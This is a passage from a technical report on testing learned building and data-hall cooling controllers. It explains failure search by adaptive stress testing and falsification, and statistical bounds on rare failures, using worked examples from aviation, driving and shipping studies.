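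### Remedies and their limits

The most direct check is to replay a recorded fault. If a chiller once tripped in the building, the tester can start the simulator in the state just before the trip, remove the chiller, and compare the simulated and recorded temperatures over the next hour. The largest error and the time taken to reach the temperature limit are more useful than the mean error. Data-centre operators can produce such records safely before the servers arrive, because engineers often test new cooling plant with electric heaters in their place. But heaters store heat and move air differently from server racks. A recording also includes the actions of whatever controller was running, and a learned controller may respond to the same trip in ways the recording doesn't cover. Most buildings also have no record of their worst possible fault.

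Running the same scenario in several models can expose an error specific to one of them. A tester might search thousands of scenarios in a fast model, then repeat the worst in a detailed one, along with some of the mild ones in case the fast model missed a failure. Jang and colleagues treated their rerun with 15-minute steps as a stand-in for a real building. The rerun is a useful test of sensitivity to the time step, but both versions had the same equipment curves and the same well-mixed air. Agreement between them is not evidence about a hot spot or an interlock that neither includes.

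Randomising the parameters deals with values that nobody knows exactly. If a building's thermal resistance and heat capacity could each be 30% too high or too low, an estimated time constant of 50 hours could be anything from about 25 to 85 hours. The tester runs each scenario with many values from that range and reports both the worst and the typical result. Taboga and colleagues vary building size, window area, insulation and air leakage in this way, and argue that training across many buildings reduces the need for an accurate model of each one. However, they keep the parameters within bounds consistent with ASHRAE standards, so a neglected building with rotten window frames may be outside the range. Randomising parameters also cannot produce faults that the model does not include, such as a stuck valve.

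Hardware-in-the-loop testing replaces part of the simulation with real equipment. In a test of a chiller plant, a computer simulates the building and calculates the temperature of the returning water. Heaters bring real water to that temperature, the real chiller cools it, and sensors send the result back to the simulation for the next step. The learned controller operates the chiller as it would in a building. This setup can reveal restart delays, slow sensors, lost messages and interlocks that nobody thought to model. A cheaper version connects real control hardware to a fully simulated plant.

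Laboratory tests are slow because real water and compressors can't run faster than real time. At two days each, the 450 combinations of conditions in the previous section would take almost two and a half years. Laboratories therefore use simulation first to choose which tests to run. *Development of a Simulation Tool for the Intelligent Building Agents Project* (Pertzborn, 2024) describes the calibration and validation of a tool for this purpose at NIST. The tool couples a model of the institute's HVAC laboratory with a virtual building, so that researchers can compare control approaches quickly and take only the most promising into the laboratory. For safety tests, laboratories should also include the approaches and scenarios that came closest to failure in simulation.

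Even when a test uses real equipment, the building is still simulated. The chiller may behave exactly as it would on site, but if the model assumes perfectly mixed air in the hall, the test would miss an overheating rack. A laboratory is also unlikely to let a test destroy a compressor, and its protective cut-outs may stop the experiment just before the point of most interest. The same method could in principle test the fans and dampers of an isolation room or a smoke-control system, but the studies described here concern temperature control. A test rig for those other systems would have to reproduce door openings, wind and leaks as well as heat.

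## How can testers search for the worst failures?

The simplest way to look for failures is to draw scenarios at random and run them until something breaks. This works for common failures but very badly for rare ones. For example, a data hall might overheat only if a chiller trips on a hot day. If one day in 20 is hot, a chiller trips on one day in 1,000, and the two are unrelated, the hall overheats on 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 of days, or one in 20,000. A tester who simulates 10,000 random days, or about 27 years, has a 61% chance of seeing no failure. With a detailed airflow model that takes three hours to simulate one day, finding the first failure would take nearly seven years of computing on average.

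Running every possible sequence of events is impractical. If any of five events can happen in each five-minute step, one hour has about 244 million possible sequences. A search instead uses the result of each run to choose the next scenario, so that more runs come close to failure.

Corso, Moss and colleagues distinguish three tasks in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. Falsification means finding any scenario in which the system breaks a stated requirement. Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the most probable failing scenario. The third task, estimating how often failures occur, needs different methods.

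### Scoring how close a run came to failure

A pass or a fail gives a search little to work with, because nearly every run is a pass. Falsification tools therefore compute a robustness value, which measures how far the run stayed from breaking the requirement. If a hall must never exceed $T_{\max}$, the usual choice is the smallest margin during an episode of length *H*:

$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le H}\,(T_{\max} - T_t)$$

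With a limit of 32 °C, a run that peaks at 29 °C has a robustness of 3 K, and one that peaks at 35 °C has a robustness of −3 K. A negative value means the controller broke the requirement, so an optimiser searches for the scenario with the lowest robustness.

*Test Case Generation for Drivability Requirements of an Automotive Cruise Controller* (2023) describes the search as a loop of generating an input within the permitted range, simulating it and scoring the result. Suppose an optimiser can vary the hour of a chiller trip and the server load. A trip at 10:00 leaves a margin of 4 K, one at 13:00 leaves 2.5 K and one at 16:00 leaves 0.8 K. The optimiser keeps the 16:00 trip, raises the load by a tenth and gets a margin of −0.6 K, which is a failure. Pass-or-fail results would not have shown which of the first three runs came closest to failing, because all three passed.

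Optimisers such as simulated annealing sometimes accept a change that moves the system further from failure, which helps them leave a region where no small change brings it closer.

Requirements with deadlines also have robustness values. Engineers often write them in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when something must be true. In an example from *Model Predictive Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022), a room must reach 20 to 25 °C at some point in the first 8 minutes, and must be in that range throughout minutes 10 to 15. If $m_t = \min(T_t - 20,\ 25 - T_t)$ is the margin at minute *t*, the standard robustness value is

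$$\rho = \min\left(\max_{0\le t\le 8} m_t,\ \min_{10\le t\le 15} m_t\right)$$

"At some point" becomes a maximum because one good moment is enough, and "throughout" becomes a minimum. A room that reaches 22 °C in time but drops to 19.5 °C at minute 12 has a robustness of min(2, −0.5) = −0.5 K.

#### Problems with the smallest margin

The smallest margin reflects only the worst moment, so exceeding a limit by 3 K for one minute gets the same score as exceeding it by 3 K for three hours. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) proposes a score that also accounts for the size of the violation over time. In a test on a simulated car transmission, a search using this score found a more severe violation than one using the smallest margin.

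The transmission test also shows a problem with units. It had limits on engine speed (4,000 rpm) and vehicle speed (100), and the traditional score took the smaller of the two raw margins. A building tester who does the same with temperature and pressure would treat a margin of 2 K and a margin of 2 Pa as equally close to failure. It makes more sense to divide each margin by an excess that would do comparable harm.

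Whether a search finds a failure can depend on the score it uses. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (2019) compares three scoring rules, max, additive and constant, using 20 searches of up to 1,000 simulations each. On the hardest version of one requirement, max found a failure in 14 searches, additive in all 20 and constant in none. On another requirement, constant found a failure in all 20 and max in 16. No rule was reliably best, so a tester who finds no failures with one score should try another before drawing any conclusion.

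### Adaptive stress testing

An optimiser that only minimises robustness tends to find extreme scenarios, such as every chiller failing on the hottest day on record, when a plant engineer already knows the hall would overheat. Adaptive stress testing (AST) instead looks for the most likely way to reach a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) set out the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing* and used it to test a system that prevents aircraft collisions.

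AST uses reinforcement learning, but the learner here is the tester's search algorithm, and its actions are the disturbances. The controller under test does not change. The search treats the simulator as a black box, so it needs no access to the equations inside. For a data hall, one run would go as follows:

1. The search resets the simulator to a starting state.
2. It chooses the next disturbance, such as an outdoor temperature, a jump in server load or a chiller trip.
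3. The learned controller receives its sensor readings and acts, and the simulator advances one step.
4. The simulator returns the probability of that disturbance and reports whether the hall has overheated.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the hall overheats or time runs out. The search then uses the total reward to choose better disturbances in the next run.

The goal is to find the disturbances $x_0, x_1, \dots$ that maximise the probability of the whole path, provided that it ends in a failure:

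$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{H-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{H-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_H \in E$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the simulator at step *t*, $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of the disturbance in that state, and *E* is the set of failure states. The reward for each step is

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

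$R_E$ is a bonus for reaching a failure. The miss distance *d* measures how close a safe run came to failure, and in a data hall it could be the smallest temperature margin in kelvins. The reward uses logarithms because RL maximises a sum, and summing the logs of the probabilities gives the log of their product. Rare disturbances reduce the reward far more than common ones, which barely affect it.

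#### The data hall again

Suppose the imaginary hall can overheat in a second way, if three independent faults with a probability of 0.001 each happen on the same day. The probability of that path is 0.001³ = 0.000000001. With a bonus of 100 and natural logarithms, the search would score four possible days like this:

| Day | Probability | Log of probability | Final reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
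| Ordinary, no fault, peaks 8 K below the limit | 0.95 | −0.1 | −8 | −8.1 |
| Hot, no fault, peaks 1 K below the limit | 0.05 | −3.0 | −1 | −4.0 |
| Hot, chiller trip, overheats | 0.00005 | −9.9 | +100 | 90.1 |
| Three independent faults, overheats | 0.000000001 | −20.7 | +100 | 79.3 |

The miss distance makes the hot day score better than the ordinary one, so the search devotes more runs to hot days even before it finds a failure. Both failures get the same bonus, but the chiller trip is 50,000 times more likely, so its total is higher by ln(50,000) = 10.8 and the search returns it. Without the bonus, the safe hot day would score higher than both failures (−4.0 against −9.9 and −20.7), so the bonus has to be large enough to outweigh the penalty for a rare path.

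This result shows that on one day in 20 the hall cannot survive a single ordinary fault. The resulting failure would happen about once in 55 years in one hall, but three or four times a year for an operator with 200 such halls. A sensible remedy is to start a standby chiller before forecast hot weather arrives. The engineer can then run the search again. If the standby fails to start one time in 100, the same path has a probability of 0.0000005, which is still 500 times that of the three independent faults, so protecting against those can wait.

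This ranking depends on accurate probabilities. If the three faulty devices share a power supply that fails on one day in 1,000, the second path has a probability of 0.001 and is 20 times more likely than the first. The search can't account for the shared supply unless someone has included it in the model.

Lee and colleagues also deliberately left severity out of the reward, so AST finds the most likely failure rather than the worst. To account for severity, a tester can repeat the search with higher thresholds, such as 32, 40 and 45 °C, and find the most likely path to each.

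A path is also only one example of a failure, and an engineer has to work out which of its details mattered. The thesis *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* gives a way to search for a general description of the disturbances that cause failures. For the hall, that description might be "a trip within two hours of the hottest time of day", which is more useful than a list of 288 five-minute steps.

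#### What the search found in aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They defined a failure as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For each encounter, the search chose how the pilots flew when ACAS X was not instructing them.

It used Monte Carlo tree search, which stores the sequences it has tried as a branching tree. At each branch point *s* it picks the option *x* with the highest value of

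$$Q(s,x) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,x)}}$$

*Q* is the average total reward of the runs that took that option, *N(s)* is the number of visits to the branch point, and *N(s,x)* is the number of times the search has tried the option there. The second term is large for rarely tried options, and *c* sets its weight. Once a run goes beyond the stored tree, the algorithm chooses the remaining steps at random.

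The search found failures in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. The researchers started from positions that were likely to lead to a near-collision, so these figures are not accident rates. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation found no failures in the same computing time as the search. In some three-aircraft encounters, every aircraft received conflicting messages and then an instruction to climb at the same rate, so none gained any vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem, which suggests that the search can find real weaknesses.

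The collision-avoidance software came as a compiled program that hid its internal state, so the search chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator. Seeds make every run repeatable without access to that state. This would be convenient for a controller that a vendor won't open up, but it suits buildings less well than aircraft. A seed produces disturbances at their natural frequency, so a chiller trip with a probability of 0.001 would still take about 1,000 draws to appear once. For rare equipment faults, it is better to let the search trigger the fault directly and lower its score according to how improbable the fault is.

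### Failures that the old controller avoids

Someone deciding whether to replace a rule-based controller needs to know which failures only the learned one has. Lee and colleagues extended their method to look for these, under the name differential adaptive stress testing. Two copies of the simulator run side by side with the same seeds, one for each controller. Written for a learned controller *L* and a rule-based controller *B*, the total reward is

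$$G = R_E\,(F_L - F_B) - d_L\,(1-F_L) + d_B\,(1-F_B) + \sum_t \left(\log p_{L,t} + \log p_{B,t}\right)$$

*F* is 1 if a controller fails and 0 otherwise, and $d_L$ and $d_B$ are the miss distances. If both controllers fail, the bonuses cancel. With a bonus of 100, a run in which the learned controller fails while the rule-based one stays 4 K below the limit scores 104, minus the penalty for improbable disturbances.

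In the chiller plant from the first section, for example, the conventional rule could start a second chiller, but the learned policies' reward penalised that step. A differential search would look for the most likely day on which the rule helps and the policy does not.

Using the same random seed in two simulators doesn't guarantee that both controllers face the same faults. If a chiller is more likely to trip under heavy load, it may trip in one simulator and not in the other. Forcing the same faults on both controllers makes the comparison fairer, but it would hide any extra trips a learned controller causes by working the chillers harder, so it is worth running the search both ways.

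Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS, in 2,700 encounters, keeping the ten best paths from each. Of the 27,000 paths, 28 contained a near-collision under ACAS X that TCAS avoided. The reverse search found 39 paths with a near-collision under TCAS that ACAS X avoided. ACAS X did better, as it did in separate studies that used random simulation, but the search revealed a weakness. ACAS X alerts pilots later, which reduces unnecessary alarms but leaves less time to respond when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

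#### Testing the next version

Developers retrain learned controllers often, and a failure recorded in one version may not recur in the next. In *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019) point out that a fixed sequence of disturbances is specific to the starting state and the system it caused to fail. They instead train an adversarial policy that chooses each disturbance according to the current state. In a building, tripping the chiller at 16:00 may do nothing once a retrained controller cools the hall earlier in the day, but tripping it when the stored cold water runs low could still cause a failure.

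In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach with ships. Their search steers several vessels towards one with an automatic collision-avoidance system. They report that the trained search works across different encounters and can remain effective against another version of the collision-avoidance system. A building operator could reuse such a search as a standard test for every software update, but should also run a new one each time, because a new version can have new weaknesses.

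### From a cheap simulator to a detailed one

A search may need tens of thousands of simulation steps, which is too many for a slow simulator. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) describes a method that first searches a faster, less detailed simulator and then adapts the failure it finds to a detailed one.

The adaptation works backwards, starting the detailed simulator near the end of the failing path, where the search needs only a few more disturbances to cause a failure. Once the search succeeds, the method moves the starting point a few steps earlier and repeats the process until the search can cause a failure from the beginning. The search doesn't have to copy the original path exactly, so it can correct for differences between the simulators. If the starting point moves back five times in a row without a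 new failure, the method discards the path as a product of the less detailed simulator's errors.

The researchers tested this on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing. The car followed a fixed driving rule, not a learned policy. These are the numbers of simulation steps before the search found a collision:

| What the cheap simulator simplified | Detailed simulator only | Detailed steps after a cheap search | Cheap steps |
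|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 44,800 | 19,760 | 25,600 |
| Values rounded to one decimal place | 46,800 | 13,320 | 57,200 |
| No filter for noisy measurements | 44,800 | 18,600 | 112,000 |
| Much simpler perception | 135,000 | 6,330 | 100,000 |

The search needed between 4.7% and 44.1% as many steps in the detailed simulator as before. But in all but the last case, the total number of steps stayed about the same or rose, so the method saves time only if steps in the simpler simulator run much faster. In three of the cases, the researchers also reused the search policy from the simpler simulator, which cut the detailed steps further, to as few as 2,750. In some other cases, however, the reused policy found no failure while a new one did.

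The method also found a failure in DriveSim, a detailed industrial simulator from Nvidia. After 265,450 steps in a less detailed simulator, the search took 4,060 steps in DriveSim and ten hours.

In a data hall, a failure that starts with a chiller trip would probably appear in both the simple and the detailed simulator. The overheating rack from the previous section would appear only in the detailed one if the simple one assumed well-mixed air. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that starting from failures found in the simple simulator can make the search worse at finding failures that only the detailed one contains. Testers should therefore reserve some computing time for searching the detailed simulator directly.

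A surrogate model can also reduce the number of resource-intensive test runs. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025), a neural network predicts the probability of failure from each starting state and helps choose the next test. The test results then correct the network, which guards against confident but wrong predictions, at least in the regions that the tests reach.

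### Has anyone tried this on buildings?

The results above come from aircraft, cars and ships. A search of the research literature found no study that applied falsification or adaptive stress testing to a learned building controller, whether for heating and cooling, hospital ventilation, smoke control or lifts.

Building studies more often test a few scenarios researchers chose in advance. Damavandi and colleagues describe one such study, in which Brandi and colleagues ran a trained heating agent in four scenarios with different weather, occupancy and temperature requirements. The agent saved 5 to 12% of heating energy and controlled the temperature better. Four scenarios can show that savings persist in different conditions, but they are very unlikely to include a rare failure.

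Some related work comes closer. The weather search by Jang and colleagues looked for conditions in which the policy's predictions were uncertain, but used them for training. Broda-Milian and colleagues searched for harmful false readings, but for a battery controller. Verification researchers also use building models as standard test problems. *Benchmarks for cyber-physical systems* (Cauchi and Abate, 2018) presents a library of them based on a real system at the University of Oxford. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) includes a model of a room that starts at 19.5 to 20 °C and must stay above 17 °C and below 23 °C despite random disturbances. A fixed formula sets the heating in this model, but a tester could replace the formula with a learned policy.

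*Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) already has much of what a search would need. It simulates six server racks that share one cooling unit, in 20-minute runs with two-second steps, random computing jobs and bursts of power. Every controller runs on the same workloads, which removes differences due to luck. Servers start to slow themselves down at 78 °C, so the robustness value could be 78 minus the temperature of the hottest rack. The most difficult case is probably a burst in all six racks at once, because they draw on the same coolant. If each rack is in a burst 2% of the time, independently of the others, all six coincide less than one ten-billionth of the time. Random runs would almost never include this case, but a single large job spread over all six racks could cause it in normal operation.

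The main practical difference from aviation is that building simulations need many more steps. Lee and colleagues' encounters lasted at most 50 steps, while three days of a heatwave take 864 five-minute steps. In a similar problem with ships, Sitorus and colleagues reduce the number of choices by letting the search set a new course only when the ship reaches a waypoint. A building search could likewise make choices only at certain events, such as the start of a day, a fault or a repair.

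### When a search finds nothing

The search found no near-collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. Lee and colleagues say they can't tell whether none was possible or the algorithm missed one. A search that finds no failures in a building controller leaves the same uncertainty, because it samples only a tiny fraction of the scenarios in a model. Only a method that covers all of those scenarios can rule failures out.

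*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) warns that AST can settle on a local optimum, a path that no small change improves even though a very different path would be better. It also notes that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the likelihood of every other failure. This limit holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, and it applies to each path separately, so many less likely paths can still add up to a large risk.

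Testers can also miss failures by searching only where they expect trouble. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) warns that the most difficult tasks may not expose every failure, and proposes testing those first while also spreading tests across the whole range of tasks. In a chiller plant, for example, the hottest day is an obvious case to test, but a policy can also do damage on a mild night with almost no load if it keeps switching a chiller on and off.

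A tester can check whether a search works by planting a failure, such as a hidden rule that shuts down the cooling when two particular faults coincide. If the search misses the planted failure, finding no failures in the real controller is very weak evidence that none exist. If the search finds it, a clean result on the real controller deserves somewhat more confidence, but only for failures that are about as hard to find. Testers should also report how many runs the search used, which disturbances it could choose and which scores it tried.

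### When the disturbances are implausible

A search that can use any disturbance can nearly always make a system fail. Qin and colleagues give the example of a pursuer in a grid that can jump straight to its target. A capture like that doesn't show how well the target can escape. In a building, the equivalent would be an outdoor temperature that rises by 20 K in five minutes. The tester should prohibit such disturbances rather than just penalize them, because a large enough failure bonus can outweigh any penalty for improbability.

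Restrictions on the search can also be too tight. Sitorus and colleagues describe earlier ship tests in which the attacking vessel could change course so often that its path became unrealistic. Limiting the vessel to waypoints made its path more plausible, but the tests then found only near-collisions. The 2026 version adds more vessels.

Even when a search considers only physically possible paths, its results can be misleading if the probabilities are wrong. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent from one step to the next, which would be a serious mistake for weather. If a hot hour has a probability of 0.05 and every hour is independent, a 72-hour heatwave has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴. The search would then rank three simultaneous equipment faults, with a probability of 10⁻⁹, as far more likely than a heatwave that many cities have every summer. The tester can avoid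 this by sampling the whole heatwave as one event, or by making each hour's probability depend on the hours before it.

*Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) addresses cases where nobody knows the probabilities. It tests a learned driving policy on a simulated motorway, where the other cars' decisions depend on one another. People labelled traffic situations as dangerous or safe, a neural network learned from the labels, and the search received a reward for dangerous situations instead of likely ones. In one of the two set-ups, the median share of unsafe moments in the failures was 32%, compared with 21% for a search that used the distance to the car ahead.

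Plant operators could label building states in the same way. For instance, they could mark a hall as dangerous when one chiller is out and little cold water is stored. That would help when there are no fault records, but the search would no longer favour likely failures, so someone who knows the plant would have to judge whether each failure it found could happen.

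## How much testing shows that failures are rare?

A search can show that a failure exists, but not how often it would happen, because it deliberately picks harsh scenarios. To estimate that, the tester has to draw scenarios at random, with each kind appearing about as often as it would in a real building. If the controller then passes every test, the strength of the evidence that failures are rare depends on how many scenarios were tested and how different they really were.

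### The bound after zero failures

Suppose a controller fails in a randomly drawn scenario with an unknown probability *p*, and the outcome of one scenario has no connection with the next. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. If *p* is large, a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. The usual convention is to rule out every value of *p* that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the solution of

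$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Engineers call the method zero-failure testing, and *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes mechanical and electrical engineering as its typical fields.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure probability (95% confidence) |
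|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A controller with 30 clean runs may be nearly perfect, or it may fail one time in eleven. The test can't tell these apart.

If each run is one building-year, a bound of 1 in 10,000 per year requires about 30,000 building-years without a failure. An owner of 1,000 buildings would need 30 years to collect them. A simple simulator that takes a minute per building-year would need three weeks on one processor, so the computing is often feasible. But the bound would then apply to the simulated building, which has perfectly mixed air and leaves out the interlocks.

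A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for one failure in 300 runs. Developers will usually want to fix the controller and rerun the scenario that failed. But the fixed controller is a new one, so the 299 clean runs of its predecessor don't count towards its bound.

Corso and colleagues describe another bound on the failure rate after a clean record, based on Hoeffding's inequality. The one-sided bound is $\sqrt{\ln(20)/(2n)}$, which gives 7% after 300 clean runs instead of 1%. The inequality is useful for scores that can take any value between 0 and 1, but for pass-or-fail results it gives a much looser bound than necessary.

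#### Adding earlier evidence

A Bayesian assessment starts with a belief about the probability of failure and updates it after each run, so earlier evidence can reduce the number of runs needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, develops a cautious version. The assessor only has to state a confidence θ that the system already meets a strict engineering goal ε. The calculation then assumes the least favourable belief consistent with that statement. After *n* clean runs, the confidence that the failure probability is below a weaker limit *b* is at least

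$$\frac{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)\,(1-b)^n}$$

Suppose the goal is a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 per year and the limit is 1 in 10,000. An assessor who starts 90% confident that the controller meets the goal needs about 8,300 building-years without a failure to become 95% confident that it meets the limit. An assessor who starts 50% confident needs about 32,700, slightly more than one with no prior belief would need.

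The saving therefore depends entirely on θ. The study suggests basing θ on the fraction of similar, apparently fault-free systems that proved free of safety faults after long operation. Learned building controllers have hardly any such record, so a θ of 90% would rest mostly on opinion.

### Why real test sets give less

Testers should count the events that could cause a failure, which are usually far fewer than the time steps. Suppose a controller can overheat the building only in a heatwave, and it stays within its limits for a year with three heatwaves. The test contains three relevant trials, so the formula gives an upper bound of 63% on the probability of failure per heatwave. Counting each of the year's 8,760 hours as a trial would give a bound of 0.034% per hour, but consecutive hours share the same weather and equipment, so they mostly repeat one another.

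#### Six buildings and five climates

The Smart Buildings Challenge runs each policy in six buildings under weather from five stations. If a policy completes all 30 scenarios without breaking a hard limit, and failures come from unpredictable combinations of building and weather, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 9.5%. But if failures depend only on how a building's air-handling units divide up the floor, all five runs in that building pass or fail together, leaving six independent draws and a bound of 39%. If failures depend only on the climate, there are five draws and the bound is 45%. A tester rarely knows which case applies, so reporting the whole range is more honest.

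The organisers' generator can produce any number of buildings. Thirty different buildings, each with its own weather station, would take the same computing time and give 30 draws in each of these cases, but the tester could no longer easily tell whether a bad result came from the building or the weather.

Repeating a run adds no evidence here because the simulator is deterministic. Goldfeder and colleagues report that the same policy in the same scenario gives an identical result every time. They run each policy-scenario pair once and rely on the variety of buildings and climates. A tester who ran all 30 scenarios 100 times could collect 3,000 results without a failure and have no more evidence than after the first 30. Random sensor noise would make the runs differ, but the extra runs would then test only the controller's response to noise.

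Independent draws also represent only the population they come from. The generator makes buildings of two to four floors, with a single hot-water system and at most ten zones per air-handling unit. A bound from these buildings is therefore weak evidence about a twelve-storey hospital.

#### Picking the winner

A clean record is also weaker evidence when the policy was selected from many. A policy that fails in 10% of scenarios has a 4% chance of passing 30 in a row, so if 100 such policies enter a competition, about four will finish without a failure. The same thing happens when a developer tests many versions and keeps the one that passed. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* considers a related case, in which the analyst chooses a classifier's operating point after the test. For a building controller, the simplest remedy is to choose the winner and then test it again in new scenarios.

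#### Allowing for dependence

Statisticians have worked on claims from dependent tests mainly for nuclear plants and vehicles. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives a theorem for calculating a cautious level of confidence when the tests may be related, which lets an assessor check how far a claim relies on independence. Its main example is the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where the target was one failure in 10,000 demands. With independent tests, 99% confidence in that target takes between 10,000 and 100,000 test demands. (The zero-failure formula gives about 46,000.)

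*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) covers systems that have failed a few times. One more failure greatly increases the amount of testing needed to show that failures are rare, and whether the failures came one after another also matters. In a building, three hours of failure in one afternoon may have a single cause, so a tester would treat them differently from three hours of failure in different months.

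### Another random seed, another controller

RL training uses random numbers to set the neural network's starting weights and to choose which actions to try. A different random seed leads to different weights, and the resulting controller may behave differently in rare situations, where it had little training experience. In McCarthy and colleagues' maze, for instance, the standard tail-averse algorithm learned the safe route in only 60% of training runs.

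Suppose a developer trains five controllers, each from a different seed, and tests each in 1,000 independent episodes. Four never fail, and the other fails in 50. Pooling the results gives 50 failures in 5,000 episodes, or 1%, with an apparent 95% range of 0.7 to 1.3%. But four of the controllers have failure rates close to zero and the fifth fails about 5% of the time, so none of them falls within that range.

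The uncertainty in the average over *S* seeds and *E* episodes per seed has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{S\,E}$$

Running more episodes reduces the uncertainty from variation between episodes, but not the uncertainty from variation between seeds. If results vary widely between seeds, a million episodes with five seeds still give a poor estimate of how the training method performs.

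The number of seeds a tester needs depends on the claim. To claim that one particular controller is safe, the tester can ignore other seeds but must test the exact weights that will run in the building. To claim that the training method reliably produces safe controllers, the tester has to treat each training run as one trial. If all five controllers in a test are clean, the upper bound on the share of bad ones is 45%. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 controllers, all clean. Five repeats are common in this field, and Jang and colleagues also used five. That is enough to compare average rewards but provides very little evidence about rare bad training runs.

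Retraining on last summer's data creates a new controller, so the count of runs without a failure starts again. A controller that keeps learning after installation never stays the same long enough to build up a record. Freezing the weights and testing each update as a separate product makes more sense in a safety-critical building.

### CVaR from few episodes

CVaR, the average over a chosen worst fraction of cases, depends on the cases that a short test is least likely to contain. Take a version of controller B from the second section that has an independent 1% chance each day of a 120 K h failure and otherwise stays within its limits. The true average of its worst 5% of days is 24 K h. A tester who simulates 100 days and averages the worst five would get one of these results:

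| Failures in the 100 days | Chance | Estimated CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0 K h |
| One | 37% | 24 K h |
| Two | 18% | 48 K h |
| Three or more | 8% | 72 K h or more |

This dangerous controller would get a perfect score in more than a third of such tests. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the recorded days, wouldn't reveal the problem. Every resample of 100 clean days is also clean, so the tester would report 0 K h with an error margin of zero.

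The relative error of an estimated failure rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. An error of about 10% therefore needs around 100 failures, which takes 10,000 days of testing if the controller fails on one day in 100. Thirty scenarios are far too few to estimate CVaR, the average result across the worst 5% of scenarios, because that 5% would be only one and a half scenarios. With a test set that small, it is better to publish every result and leave CVaR out.

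### Estimating rare failures with fewer runs

Importance sampling makes rare conditions common in the simulation, then corrects for having done so. Lee and colleagues mention it among the methods that other researchers have used to speed up the discovery of rare events. If the real building would produce scenario *x* with probability *f(x)* and the tester draws it with probability *g(x)*, the estimate is

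$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(\text{run } i \text{ fails})\;\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

Suppose a data hall overheats only on days with a chiller trip, and a trip happens on one day in 1,000. The tester simulates 400 days, all with a trip, and the hall overheats on 20 of them. Days with a trip are 1,000 times more common in the test than in reality, so each failure has a weight of 0.001. The estimate is 20 × 0.001 / 400 = 0.00005 per day, or about one failure in 55 years. Ordinary random simulation would need about 400,000 days to produce as many trips.

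With 20 failures, chance alone means that the true share of trip days that end in failure could reasonably be anywhere from 3% to 8%, or 0.00003 to 0.00008 failures per day. Wrong assumptions can introduce much larger errors.

The trip rate has to be estimated, usually from maintenance records. If the plant had three trips in 3,000 days, the 95% range for the rate is about 0.0002 to 0.003 per day, which is much wider than the range from the simulation.

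The tester also has to pair trips with the weather in which they really tend to occur. Suppose all 20 failures were on hot days, which make up 5% of the year, and the tester paired trips with days chosen evenly from the year. If a trip is really ten times as likely on a hot day as on any other, about 34% of trips fall on hot days. The failure rate is then 0.00034 per day, seven times the estimate.

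The most serious assumption is that nothing fails without a trip. A tester might check this by simulating 3,000 days without one. If no failures occur, the upper bound on the failure rate for such days is 0.001, which is 20 times the rate estimated from trips. Reducing the bound to 0.00005 would take 60,000 such days without a failure. Importance sampling therefore needs few simulations to estimate the rate of failures that the tester already knows about, but bounding the rate of all other failures still takes a large amount of ordinary testing.

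Weights can also make an estimate unstable. If half of all real days have an ordinary server load but only 1% of simulated days do, each of those simulated days has a weight of 50, and a single failure among them would dominate the estimate.

The cross-entropy method, which Lee and colleagues also mention, chooses the sampling distribution automatically. It runs a batch of scenarios, keeps the worst tenth or so, fits a new distribution to them, and repeats until failures are common. It then applies the same weights. If the first batches happen to favour one kind of failure, later ones may include hardly any others.

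#### Multilevel splitting

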